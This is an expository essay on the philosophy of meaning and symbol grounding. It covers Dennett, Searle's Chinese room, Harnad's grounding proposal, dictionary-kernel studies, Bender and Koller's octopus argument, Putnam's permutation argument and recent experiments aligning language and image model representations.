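1. "Coffee" on the list means coffee because its writer takes it to stand for coffee.
2. The writer can do this only by having a thought about coffee.
3. If that thought also got its meaning from an interpreter, the interpreter would need a thought about coffee too, and so on.
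4. So unless the series goes on for ever or loops back on itself, some meaning is original.

This is a good argument that interpretation can't be the source of all meaning. It doesn't show that only minds have original meaning, or that original meaning has no explanation. If Millikan is right about frogs, the signal that makes a frog snap means there is food, even though nobody interprets it.

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) denies that anything has original meaning. His main example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters an internal state, Q. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and we call that a mistake because the machine's makers and owners want it to detect quarters.

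Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same metal stock as quarters, so a standard machine can't tell the two apart. A balboa that triggers Q is a fake in the United States but the right coin in Panama, where the quarter is the fake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett says that whether the machine is correct when it accepts its first balboa depends on how it got there. If the local drinks company chose it because it could detect balboas, it is correct from the start, but if it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing.

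Jerry Fodor had dismissed such examples as irrelevant, because a vending machine has only derived meaning. Dennett replies that people are no different. Suppose Jones thinks he sees a horse, and we then take him to a planet whose horse-like animals, called schmorses, are a different species. When he looks at one, he could be wrongly thinking "horse" or rightly thinking "schmorse". Fodor and Searle think there is a fact about which, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there is no such deeper fact, and he counts Haugeland and Millikan on his side.

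Dennett stops the regress by treating people as artefacts of natural selection, which designed our bodies to protect and spread our genes. But natural selection has no mind and doesn't interpret anything. If our thoughts get their meaning from it, that meaning doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, which is what "original" meant. Dennett's denial of original meaning is therefore less drastic than it sounds. His more important claims are that a thought's meaning can be indeterminate, and that having a designer doesn't by itself make a machine's states inferior to ours. The vending machine supports the first claim only for unusual moments such as its arrival in Panama, since after ten years in Ohio there is little doubt about which coin it is for.

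### Searle's Chinese room

Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, though this is never stated in the story.

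Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules match symbols purely by their shapes and tell him which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that strong AI is false:

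1. If strong AI is true, whatever runs the right program understands the Chinese stories.
2. Searle runs the program.
3. Searle doesn't understand the stories.
4. So strong AI is false.

Searle later put the argument more generally, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a derivation from axioms. Programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone isn't sufficient for content, so a program alone isn't sufficient for a mind. The room is meant to support the third premise, which supporters of strong AI are least likely to accept.

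According to the systems reply, the system as a whole understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it, along with the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scrap paper. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do every calculation in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese, so the system, as a part of him, could not understand it either.

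That last step doesn't follow, because parts can have properties that the whole lacks. For example, a choir can include a soprano without being one. Searle has a better answer to the suggestion that there are two subsystems in his head, one for each language. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to say that the Chinese one understands more is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the question at issue. However, his opponents can make a similar objection, because Searle's being unaware of understanding Chinese is weak evidence about a system that he merely operates. The example shows that good answers don't prove understanding, but it doesn't show that the system has none.

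The robot reply is that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot from inside it, with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs. Searle responds that anyone who adds these causal links with the world concedes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He also argues that he could sit inside the robot himself, receiving symbols from the camera and sending out symbols that move the arms, without knowing where any of the symbols came from or what they did.

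Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, thinks the second point fails. Searle can do everything a program does because a program is the same whatever carries it out, but seeing and grasping depend on the physical system that does them. Searle doesn't become the camera or the arm by following rules on paper, so he is no longer doing everything the robot does, and his own failure to understand is weaker evidence that the robot doesn't understand. This seems right, though it only reopens the question of whether the robot would understand anything.

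Searle's argument is about understanding, not reference. The symbol for "hamburger" that he hands out may well refer to hamburgers, because Chinese speakers wrote the stories and the programmers wrote the rules with that meaning in mind. Searle also accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain a kind of machine, and he held that an artificial one could think if it had the brain's causal powers.

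### Harnad's problem

Searle's room suggests that symbols can be meaningful to everyone except the system that uses them. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned this into a problem for theories on which thinking *is* the manipulation of symbols. He gave an exact definition of the kind of system he meant. A symbol system has:

1. arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer;
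2. explicit rules for manipulating the tokens;
3. rules that themselves consist of such tokens;
4. manipulation that depends only on the tokens' shapes, not on their meanings;
5. ways of combining and recombining tokens;
6. simple tokens;
7. strings composed of simple tokens;
8. a systematic interpretation, on which the tokens can stand for objects and the strings can describe states of affairs.

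A thermostat isn't a symbol system. We can describe it as following the rule "turn on the heating below 70 degrees", but it contains no tokens that spell out this rule and could be recombined to form others.

A system meets the eighth condition if someone can interpret its symbols, even if they mean nothing to the system. Harnad asks how the interpretation could belong to the system itself rather than being merely "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

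Harnad illustrates the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would find only more unfamiliar characters in each definition. This would be very hard but perhaps not impossible, since people have deciphered ancient scripts using a language they already spoke and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks that someone with no first language and no experience of the world could never get from the characters to what they mean, and that a mind made only of symbols would be in the same position. He adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

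### Harnad's solution

To avoid defining symbols only by other symbols, Harnad proposes connecting some of them to things that aren't symbols. His proposal has three stages, which he explains with the word "horse".

The first is to form icons, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. A horse casts many different shapes on your retinas as it moves. By comparing icons, you can tell two horses apart or judge how alike they are. But you can't identify either as a horse this way, because there are endlessly many icons, and those of horses gradually become more like those of mules and donkeys.

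You therefore also need a category detector, which ignores most of the icon and keeps the features that reliably separate horses from things you might confuse with them. Evolution may have supplied some detectors, but you presumably learned the one for horses. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn this detector from icons and feedback about their correct names. The name "horse" then connects to the detector.

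Finally, you can combine names. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, then you can learn a new word by description:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". This also explains the case of Russell's reader who knows about halyards only from books. If they have handled ropes and seen sails, the definition partly connects the word to actual halyards.

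Harnad thinks an icon of a horse no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. Even the name "horse" doesn't yet mean "this is a horse" when someone merely produces it in front of horses. Meaning arises only once names can combine into statements. To pass his behavioural test, a system must be able to tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He accepts that passing wouldn't guarantee that the system had any subjective experience of meaning.

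### How many words need grounding

Harnad's proposal is more plausible if a small number of words can support all the rest. The way to count them is easiest to see in a tiny dictionary. This one has seven entries and takes grammatical words such as "not" and "someone" for granted:

- child: someone with a parent
- parent: someone with a child
- female: not male
- male: not female
- mother: female parent
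- father: male parent
- grandmother: mother of a parent

To draw it as a graph, put an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define:

- child ⇄ parent
- male ⇄ female
- parent → mother ← female
- parent → father ← male
- parent → grandmother ← mother

"Child" and "parent" form a circle, and so do "male" and "female". If you know neither word in a circle, looking them up won't help, so you need at least one word from each. Two words are enough. If you know "parent" and "female", you can work out "child", "male" and "mother", and then "father" and "grandmother". The smallest set isn't unique, because any other pair with one word from each circle would also work.

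In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues proved that this works for any dictionary. You can learn all the other words from their definitions if and only if the words you already know include at least one from every circle. If they miss a circle, no word in that circle can be the first you learn, because each one's definition uses another word in the circle. If they include a word from every circle, the unknown words form no circles among themselves, so at least one of them has a definition made entirely of words you know. Once you learn that word, the same is true of those that remain, so you can learn them all.

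In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues applied the method to four English dictionaries. They kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and only the first meaning of each. They then repeatedly removed every word that no remaining definition used, which in the tiny dictionary removes "father" and "grandmother", and then "mother". They called the remaining words the kernel and searched it for the smallest set that could define everything else.

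| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 1,094 |

The smallest sets contain about 1.5% of the words. The sets for the two larger dictionaries are approximate because the search takes too long to complete.

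The kernel consists only partly of concrete words that children learn by pointing. About three-quarters of a typical kernel is a "core", in which definitions lead from any word to any other. People use core words more often than other words and learn them younger, but on average they are no more concrete than the 90% of the dictionary outside the kernel. The smallest sets mix core words with more concrete ones from the rest of the kernel.

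The exact numbers deserve little weight, partly because the method treats a definition as an unordered bag of words, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would count as the same. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) adds that it is difficult to identify which sense of a word a definition uses. Real definitions are also rarely complete enough to pick out exactly the right things, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that their result holds in principle but not necessarily in practice. Still, the result makes it plausible that people need to learn only a small part of their vocabulary directly.

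The result shows that the starting words need some source of meaning other than definitions, and Blondin Massé and colleagues say that they assume such a source. It doesn't show that the words have to be connected to the senses. If they could get their meaning in some other way, the same graph would show how to extend that meaning to the rest of the language.

### Objections to the solution

Coelho Mollo and Millière press the most basic objection, that a link to a sensory pattern isn't yet a link to an object. Harnad says there is no problem about what his detectors pick out, because the connection is purely causal. But a purely causal connection brings back the disjunction problem, since a cow on a dark night can set off a horse detector too.

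Harnad's appeal to feedback gives him a better answer than his appeal to causes does. If learning shaped the detector to respond to horses, then its response to a cow is a mistake. This is close to Dretske's account of learned functions, and it has the same difficulty with horse-shaped things.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi (2005) object to where the feedback comes from. They reviewed fifteen years of proposed solutions and concluded that none met a strict standard they call the zero semantical commitment condition. Under this condition, a system may start with abilities to perceive and compute, but it may not start with any meanings or get them from someone who already has them. Harnad's network fails if a trainer labels the pictures "horse" and "not horse", because the trainer already knows what a horse is. Taddeo and Floridi think that networks without a trainer also fail, because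 their designers build in the features that matter.

The condition makes sense for a theory of how meaning could arise where there was none, but it is too strict as a test of whether a particular speaker's words mean anything to them, because children also learn "horse" from adults who know what horses are. Feedback also doesn't always come from a teacher. Harnad says that we learn categories by trial and error when we eat things as well as when we name them. Someone who gets sick from a poisonous mushroom can learn to avoid that kind even if nobody tells them it is poisonous.

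In 2008, the Belgian computer scientist Luc Steels announced that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. His evidence came from language games between robots. In one series of experiments, software agents took turns to control two cameras pointed at a board of coloured shapes. The speaker chose a shape, found a feature that distinguished it from the others, such as being red or on the left, and produced a word for that feature, inventing one if necessary. The hearer guessed which shape the speaker had chosen. Both then strengthened or weakened their links between words and features, depending on whether the guess was right. After many games, the agents had developed a shared vocabulary without being given one.

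This is an advance on a trainer with labelled pictures, since the agents' own success determined which words stayed in use. It still doesn't fully meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition, because Steels's team designed the game and decided what counted as winning. But if evolution can give a frog's signal its function, it isn't obvious why a designer's choice of game would stop the agents' words from referring to shapes. Steels's claim is more doubtful if solving the problem requires the words to mean something *to* the agents. A guessing game about coloured shapes can't show that they understand anything, and Harnad would want them to do far more of what people can do.

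### Whether language models avoid the problem

Modern language models don't fit Harnad's definition of a symbol system well. He held in 1990 that neural networks were not symbol systems, because their patterns of connections don't combine by explicit rules. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, a 2026 paper on grounding in language models, makes a similar point about current models, and philosophers now state a separate version of the grounding problem for vectors. But a text-only model still resembles someone who has only the Chinese dictionary in one important way, since it learns only from words.

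Harnad thinks this resemblance shows that a text-only model can't get any grounding from definitions, however many it has, because it has no directly grounded words to start from. In his dialogue with GPT-4, he tells it that it lacks grounding just as a dictionary does. A dictionary's words depend on the grounding of the people who wrote it, and the model's words depend on that of the people who wrote its training data. The model can still teach you a new word, because you already have grounding for the words in its explanation.

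The dictionary studies fit well with this but don't establish it. The graph shows that definitions need some starting point outside themselves. Harnad's argument also requires that a model trained on text can't have such a starting point, and dictionaries are poor evidence for that. Training changes a model's internal states in response to how people describe the world, and a dictionary has no comparable process.

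In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reach a conclusion close to Harnad's. They say that language models *circumvent* the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text written by people who have already connected their words with the world. People made these connections by perceiving and handling things, and by holding one another responsible for what they say. In their view, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France.

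They compare two routes from a question to an answer. On one, a person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person writes a prompt, the model produces an output, and the person interprets that. For a person in situation h, the model's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

where P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader takes from the output and P_human(h) is the set that the reliable texts support. Suppose Alice asks what plants need for photosynthesis. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is sound, though it leaves out water. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" isn't sound, because the texts don't support "soil". Floridi and colleagues call this kind of failure a hallucination.

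The formula is a reasonable way to define reliability, but it doesn't show that models lack grounding. In their diagram, an arrow labelled "experience" runs from people to the world, but none runs from the model. They assumed this difference when they drew the diagram, so the mathematics can't be evidence for it. It also doesn't follow that a lack of grounding makes hallucinations inevitable. People can perceive the world and still make things up, while a pocket calculator has no grounding in Harnad's sense and rarely gets a sum wrong.

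Floridi and colleagues extend their conclusion to models that process images and to today's robots. They argue that a photograph is a representation that people made with a camera, so a model that links "Paris" with pixels has only linked two representations. They say that a robot likewise processes sensor data and lacks the experience that people have. This is less convincing, because human eyes also turn light into signals, which the brain then processes. If the difference is conscious experience, the argument is no longer about whether words connect with things, since the frog's signal could be about food even if the frog is not conscious.

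Other writers think models may not need to avoid the problem. *Understanding AI* (2024) concludes that language models already have an elementary kind of grounding, partly because large amounts of text mirror the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the right patterns of words occurring together would be enough for grounding if they were caused in the right way. On this proposal, people who rode trams and then wrote about them help connect a model's word "tram" to trams.

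Floridi and colleagues accept that these people supply a connection, and even that some of a model's internal states may track things in the world, but they object that the connection is borrowed. The shopping list borrows its meaning from people who *use* the word to mean coffee. The model's case is not quite the same, because the writers of the training data shaped the model's states, and that doesn't make them the interpreters of those states. If a state's history can give it original meaning, as Dretske and Millikan think, the presence of other people's writing in that history doesn't by itself rule that out.

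## What can be learned from the arrangement of words alone

A text-only model's only evidence about trams is where the word "tram" appears among other words. People who had ridden trams wrote many of those words, but the rides themselves are not in the data. How much could a learner work out about what words stand for from their arrangement alone?

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding). By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents:

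M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and each pair (e, i) in M links an expression e to an intent i that a speaker could use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open, so the intent concerns something outside language. An expression also has a standing meaning, which stays the same every time it is used, and they hold that this meaning also connects language to things outside it.

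Given these definitions, the argument is short:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. The training data of a text-only model contains expressions and nothing else.
3. A learner can't recover a relation from data that contains only one side of it.
4. So a text-only model can't learn meaning.

The third step is the doubtful one, because one side of a relation can contain information about the other. A lighthouse keeper's log might record only when the keeper lit the lamp. Those times change with the sunset, so a reader could find the cycle of the seasons in them. But only a reader who already knew about the sun could say what the cycle represented.

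Bender and Koller support the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, and the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to send that in similar contexts. The reply makes sense to A only because A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller think the octopus fails here because it has no idea what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

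Part of the octopus argument was a prediction about behaviour, and it has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller sent the bear message to the language model GPT-2 in 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, models trained almost entirely on text were giving sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller had argued that more text wouldn't help, because people always find new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That would be right if the octopus could only memorise, but a learner that has picked up how descriptions of sticks, weapons and large animals relate to one another can answer a message that nobody has sent before.

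The conclusion about meaning in "Climbing towards NLU" could still be true. The quality of a system's answers doesn't prove or disprove that it understands. Many fluent English speakers, for example, would have nothing useful to say about a coconut catapult.

Two of Bender and Koller's other thought experiments are more tightly controlled. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without receiving any program's inputs and outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a huge collection of unlabelled photographs, with nothing connecting the two. It then has to answer questions about a new photograph, such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous, intentionally so, because the training data leaves out what the answers depend on.

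They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it, and toddlers learn a new word from an adult who is attending to the same object as they are, but not from a speaker hidden behind a screen. This is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, which learn from far more words than any child hears. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

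*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* suggests a way the octopus could learn what the islanders' words refer to. If it had a camera, it could compute a vector for each of its pictures and look for a transformation that aligns these with its vectors for the words. After matching some words to pictures, it could use the same transformation to work out roughly what a coconut looks like without having seen one. This partly concedes Bender and Koller's point, because a camera supplies information that isn't text. But nobody would have told the octopus which word went with which picture, and they thought the task was hopeless without such pairings.

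### What an ideal learner could get from assertions

Java code on GitHub contains some clues about what programs do. Programmers write tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", where the assertion stops the program if x doesn't equal 3, and they usually write assertions that they expect to hold. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some grounding from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

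Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far such clues could take an ideal learner. In their model, an assertion is an answer to the question of whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, where the context is the text before and after them. Writing ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ, the answer is

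ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner may ask any finite number of these questions, and the answers are always right. Real text gives a learner less help, because people choose what to write and are sometimes wrong. The learner then has to produce a representation of each expression. It succeeds if a second program, which can't ask questions, can use two of these representations to tell whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

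They proved that emulation is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it makes sense, as in simple arithmetic, where "2+2" is 4 in any sum. They call such languages strongly transparent. The learner's method is simple:

1. List all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first.
2. Take the expression to be represented, say "2+2", and ask whether it has the same value as the first string on the list, then the second, and so on.
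3. Stop at the first match, here "4", and use its place on the list as the representation.

"1+3" also stops at "4", so it gets the same representation as "2+2", while "2+3" gets a different one. The search always ends, because every expression matches itself.

Learning that "2+2" and "1+3" have the same value doesn't amount to reference, because the learner has no way to tell that the value is a number. It would have received exactly the same answers if the numerals stood for beads on an endless string, with "+" defined to match.

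The second theorem concerns languages in which an expression's value can depend on its context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small programs, each defining a function leq() that checks whether some number n is less than M. n varies from program to program. M is the same throughout the language, but the learner doesn't know it, and it could be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to represent leq() and True well enough to tell in which programs they have the same value.

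Suppose the learner asks about the programs where n is 5, 100 and 1,000,000, and each time the answer is that leq() equals True. It would get these answers if M were infinite, but also if M were 1,000,001. It therefore ends up with the same representations in both cases, even though the two languages disagree about the program where n is 2,000,000. For any finite list of questions, some value of M just above the largest n on the list gives the same answers as an infinite M. So no program can emulate every language in the family.

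This impossibility result holds, but it gives little support to the idea that the learner lacks contact with the world. Someone who could run the programs would fail too, because running one with n = 5 and getting "True" provides the same information as asking whether leq() equals True. Only a person who could look M up would do better. The difficulty comes from having to be right about infinitely many cases after checking finitely many. If n can't exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough, since each can halve the range in which M might lie.

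Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder to learn than code. In their model, unlike in English, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, so "the dog" couldn't refer to one dog on Monday and another on Tuesday unless the words around it changed. Their definition also allows no mistakes, whereas people can understand a language and still make them. A more tolerant standard might give a different answer.

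### Newman's objection and the permutation argument

The beads illustrate a much older problem, first raised as an objection to Russell. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world outside our minds. We know the pattern of relations among its parts, but not what the parts or the relations are like in themselves. The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman replied the next year that this would be almost no knowledge at all.

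Suppose each member of a family of six is paired with a different sock from a drawer of six, and one sock "begets" another whenever the first sock's person is a parent of the second's. The socks then have the same structure as the family. This works with any six things, because in logic any set of pairs counts as a relation. So if you know only that *some* relation arranges the things in the drawer like a family tree, you know only that there are at least six of them. Russell wrote to Newman that Newman had made it obvious the claim was "either false or trivial".

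Putnam later used a similar idea to argue that the truth of whole sentences can't fix what their words refer to. The argument works even in a very small world. Suppose a field contains only Nora, a horse and a cow. Nora is riding the horse, and the cow is asleep. The language has three names, "Nora", "Dobbin" and "Daisy", and two other expressions, "rides" and "is asleep". Here are two ways of assigning things to the words:

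| Word | Usual assignment | Shifted assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Nora" | Nora | the horse |
| "Dobbin" | the horse | the cow |
| "Daisy" | the cow | Nora |
| "rides" | relates Nora to the horse | relates the horse to the cow |
| "is asleep" | applies to the cow | applies to Nora |

"Nora rides Dobbin" is true on the usual assignment, because Nora is riding the horse. It is also true on the shifted one, because "Nora" refers to the horse, "Dobbin" to the cow, and "rides" relates the horse to the cow. "Dobbin rides Nora" is false on both. The language has twelve simple sentences, nine with "rides" and three with "is asleep", and each has the same truth value on both assignments. Words such as "not", "and" and "everything" don't distinguish the assignments, since the truth of sentences containing them depends on which simple sentences are true.

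The same method works for a world of any size. A shift s moves every object to another object's place, with no two ending up in the same place. Each name that referred to x now refers to s(x), and each predicate applies to s(x) exactly when it used to apply to x. The method also works when the facts change. On the shifted assignment, "is asleep" applies to Nora whenever the cow is asleep, so if the cow wakes up, "Daisy is asleep" becomes false on both assignments. Each sentence therefore has the same truth conditions on both assignments, as well as the same truth value.

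Adding more text doesn't settle which assignment is correct. If someone writes "Daisy is a cow", the shifted assignment makes "cow" apply to Nora. If they write "The name 'Daisy' refers to a cow", the shifted assignment also changes what "refers" means.

### Natural meanings and conceptual roles

According to a causal theory of reference, "Daisy" refers to the cow because people gave the name to that cow. Putnam thought that this explanation just adds another sentence, whose word "gave" could be reinterpreted like the others. The American philosopher David Lewis pointed out the mistake in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). A causal theory requires the right causal link between the word and the cow to exist, not just a sentence about the link to come out true. Lewis's point defends causal theories well, but the link isn't part of the arrangement of words, so Putnam's argument still stands against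 the idea that arrangement alone is enough for reference.

Lewis's own answer relied on what he called naturalness, the degree to which a way of grouping things follows real similarities. Riding is a fairly natural relation. The shifted meaning of "rides" is less natural, because it is the relation that the horse has to the cow if Nora is riding the horse. According to Lewis, when two assignments fit everything people say equally well, the correct one gives the words more natural meanings.

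Many philosophers doubt that such a ranking of groupings exists in the world itself, but it would explain why the shifted assignment seems so perverse. The ranking wouldn't help with symmetrical cases. If Nora had two identical horses and people said exactly the same things about both, swapping their names would leave every other word with its usual, natural meaning. A learner would also need a way to find the natural assignment, and a preference for simple patterns might provide one if the patterns that are simple for the learner are also the natural ones.

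Knowing what one word means can also settle much of what the others refer to. Suppose you know independently that "rides" means riding, and that "Nora rides Dobbin" is true. Only Nora is riding anything, and she is riding only the horse, so those two names must refer to them. If the three names stand for different things, "Daisy" refers to the cow. Newman's objection is limited in the same way, because it works only when you are free to choose any relation. You can always define a relation among six socks that has the structure of a family tree, but the socks don't fit if the relation has to be parenthood.

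In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that the debate puts too much weight on reference. They think a word's meaning consists mostly of its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts and what people infer from it. For example, if someone is a grandmother, people can infer that she is female and has a child who has a child. A word can also be meaningful when nobody can point to what it means, as with "justice". Piantadosi and Hill think language models probably learn conceptual roles from text and so capture an important part of meaning.

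This is quite convincing for "grandmother" but less so for "horse" and "cow", because the shifted assignment leaves all the links between words unchanged, so their conceptual roles can't determine which animal is which. One can extend a concept's role to include perception and action, such as Nora's reaching for the sugar when she sees a horse, but a text-only model can't learn those parts through perception and action of its own. Roles also differ from person to person. A vet draws more conclusions from "horse" than a four-year-old does, and supporters need to explain how much overlap is enough for the two to mean the same thing by it.

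Some of the disagreement with Bender and Koller is over the word "meaning". They define it as a link to something outside language, while Piantadosi and Hill define it largely by links between concepts. Both sides could accept that a model has learned that horses are bigger than dogs and eat hay, and still disagree about whether it has learned what "horse" means.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

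The logic rules out recovering reference from the arrangement of words alone. Recent experiments measure how distinctive the arrangement of real words is, which the logic doesn't settle.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program called vec2vec to translate between the outputs of two embedding models, which each turn a passage of text into a single vector. Two such models usually produce vectors for the same passage that have no obvious similarity. The researchers used a million passages for one model and a million different passages for the other, so vec2vec had no matching pairs to learn from.

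The program converts vectors from both models into a shared space and back out. It is trained to meet several goals at once. A second network, trained to spot translated vectors, should be unable to tell them from genuine ones. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started. Passages that were close together before translation should stay close together afterwards.

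To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated the vector for a new passage and checked whether, out of 8,192 candidates, the nearest was the other model's vector for the same passage. Between models built on different underlying networks, it was the nearest 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% without translation. But they had to train the method several times from different starting points and keep the best attempt, and it did little better than chance when any of the main demands was removed. On hospital records, which differ a lot from the Wikipedia text used in training, it succeeded 1% to 60% of the time with the same pairs of models.

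So different models trained on different text learn much the same structure, and that structure is distinctive enough to line up without a dictionary. But both models learned only from text. Two octopuses that had tapped different cables could match what they had learned in this way and still not know what a coconut was. Jha and colleagues also tried translating text vectors to and from CLIP, which had learned from captioned pictures, and the results were much weaker, ranging from 0% to 35% going into CLIP and from 0% to 72% coming out.

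### Matching words to pictures

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) ran an experiment much closer to Bender and Koller's test with the unlabelled photographs. They took language models and image models, calculated one average vector for each kind of thing, and tried to match pictures to words from similarities alone.

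Words can be matched to photographs by comparing similarities alone, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an image model rates the similarity of three groups of photographs, P, Q and R, as 0.8 for P and Q, 0.2 for P and R, and 0.3 for Q and R. A language model gives 0.8 for "cat" and "dog", 0.2 for "dog" and "aeroplane", and 0.3 for "cat" and "aeroplane". R must be the aeroplanes, because it is unlike both of the others. Only the small difference between 0.2 and 0.3 identifies P as the dogs and Q as the cats. If those two numbers were equal, swapping the cats and the dogs would fit just as well.

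In general, the program looks for the pairing π that makes the total mismatch as small as possible:

Σᵢⱼ ℓ(Xᵢⱼ, Yπ(i)π(j))

Here Xᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture groups i and j, Yπ(i)π(j) is the similarity between the words paired with them, and ℓ measures how much the two similarities differ. With ten kinds of thing there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to find the best one with certainty.

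Random guessing would get 10% of the pairs right. Most of the models did better, and the best reached 80% on one set of ten and 100% on another. The best image model, DINOv2, had trained on pictures without captions.

The test was easier than it sounds, because Schnaus and colleagues used existing labels to decide which photographs belonged to the same group. When a program had to sort the photographs into groups by itself, the best accuracy in naming them was 51%. For larger sets, they chose kinds of thing whose pictures and words they already knew to match well, and accuracy still fell as the sets grew. They don't expect the method to work for an idea like freedom of speech, which people write about but can't photograph.

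Even so, the results count against the strict version of Bender and Koller's claim, because text and unlabelled photographs, kept entirely apart, do contain some information about which words go with which things. Matching ten words to ten piles of photographs still falls far short of counting the jumping dogs. The results don't conflict with Newman or Putnam, because Schnaus and colleagues fixed a relation in advance by telling the program to match similarity between words with similarity between pictures. This has the same effect as telling someone that "rides" means riding.

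Earlier experiments also relied on outside help of this sort. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the way text-trained models arrange colour words partly matches the way a standard model of human vision arranges the colours, and that the match is better for warm colours than for cool ones. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and recovered the positions of the pieces from its internal states. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered the latitudes and longitudes of places from the internal states of a language model. In each case the researchers already had the colour chart, the board or the map, and used it to interpret the model.

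### Whether models are converging

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that larger and better models of text and images are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. If the hypothesis is right, the match between how models represent words and pictures should keep improving as the models grow.

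Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why bigger models can look more alike than they are. Bigger models use longer vectors, and many similarity measures give longer vectors higher scores by chance when the number of test items stays the same. Bigger models also have more layers, and researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 10-layer models give 100 chances of a lucky match, while two 40-layer models give 1,600.

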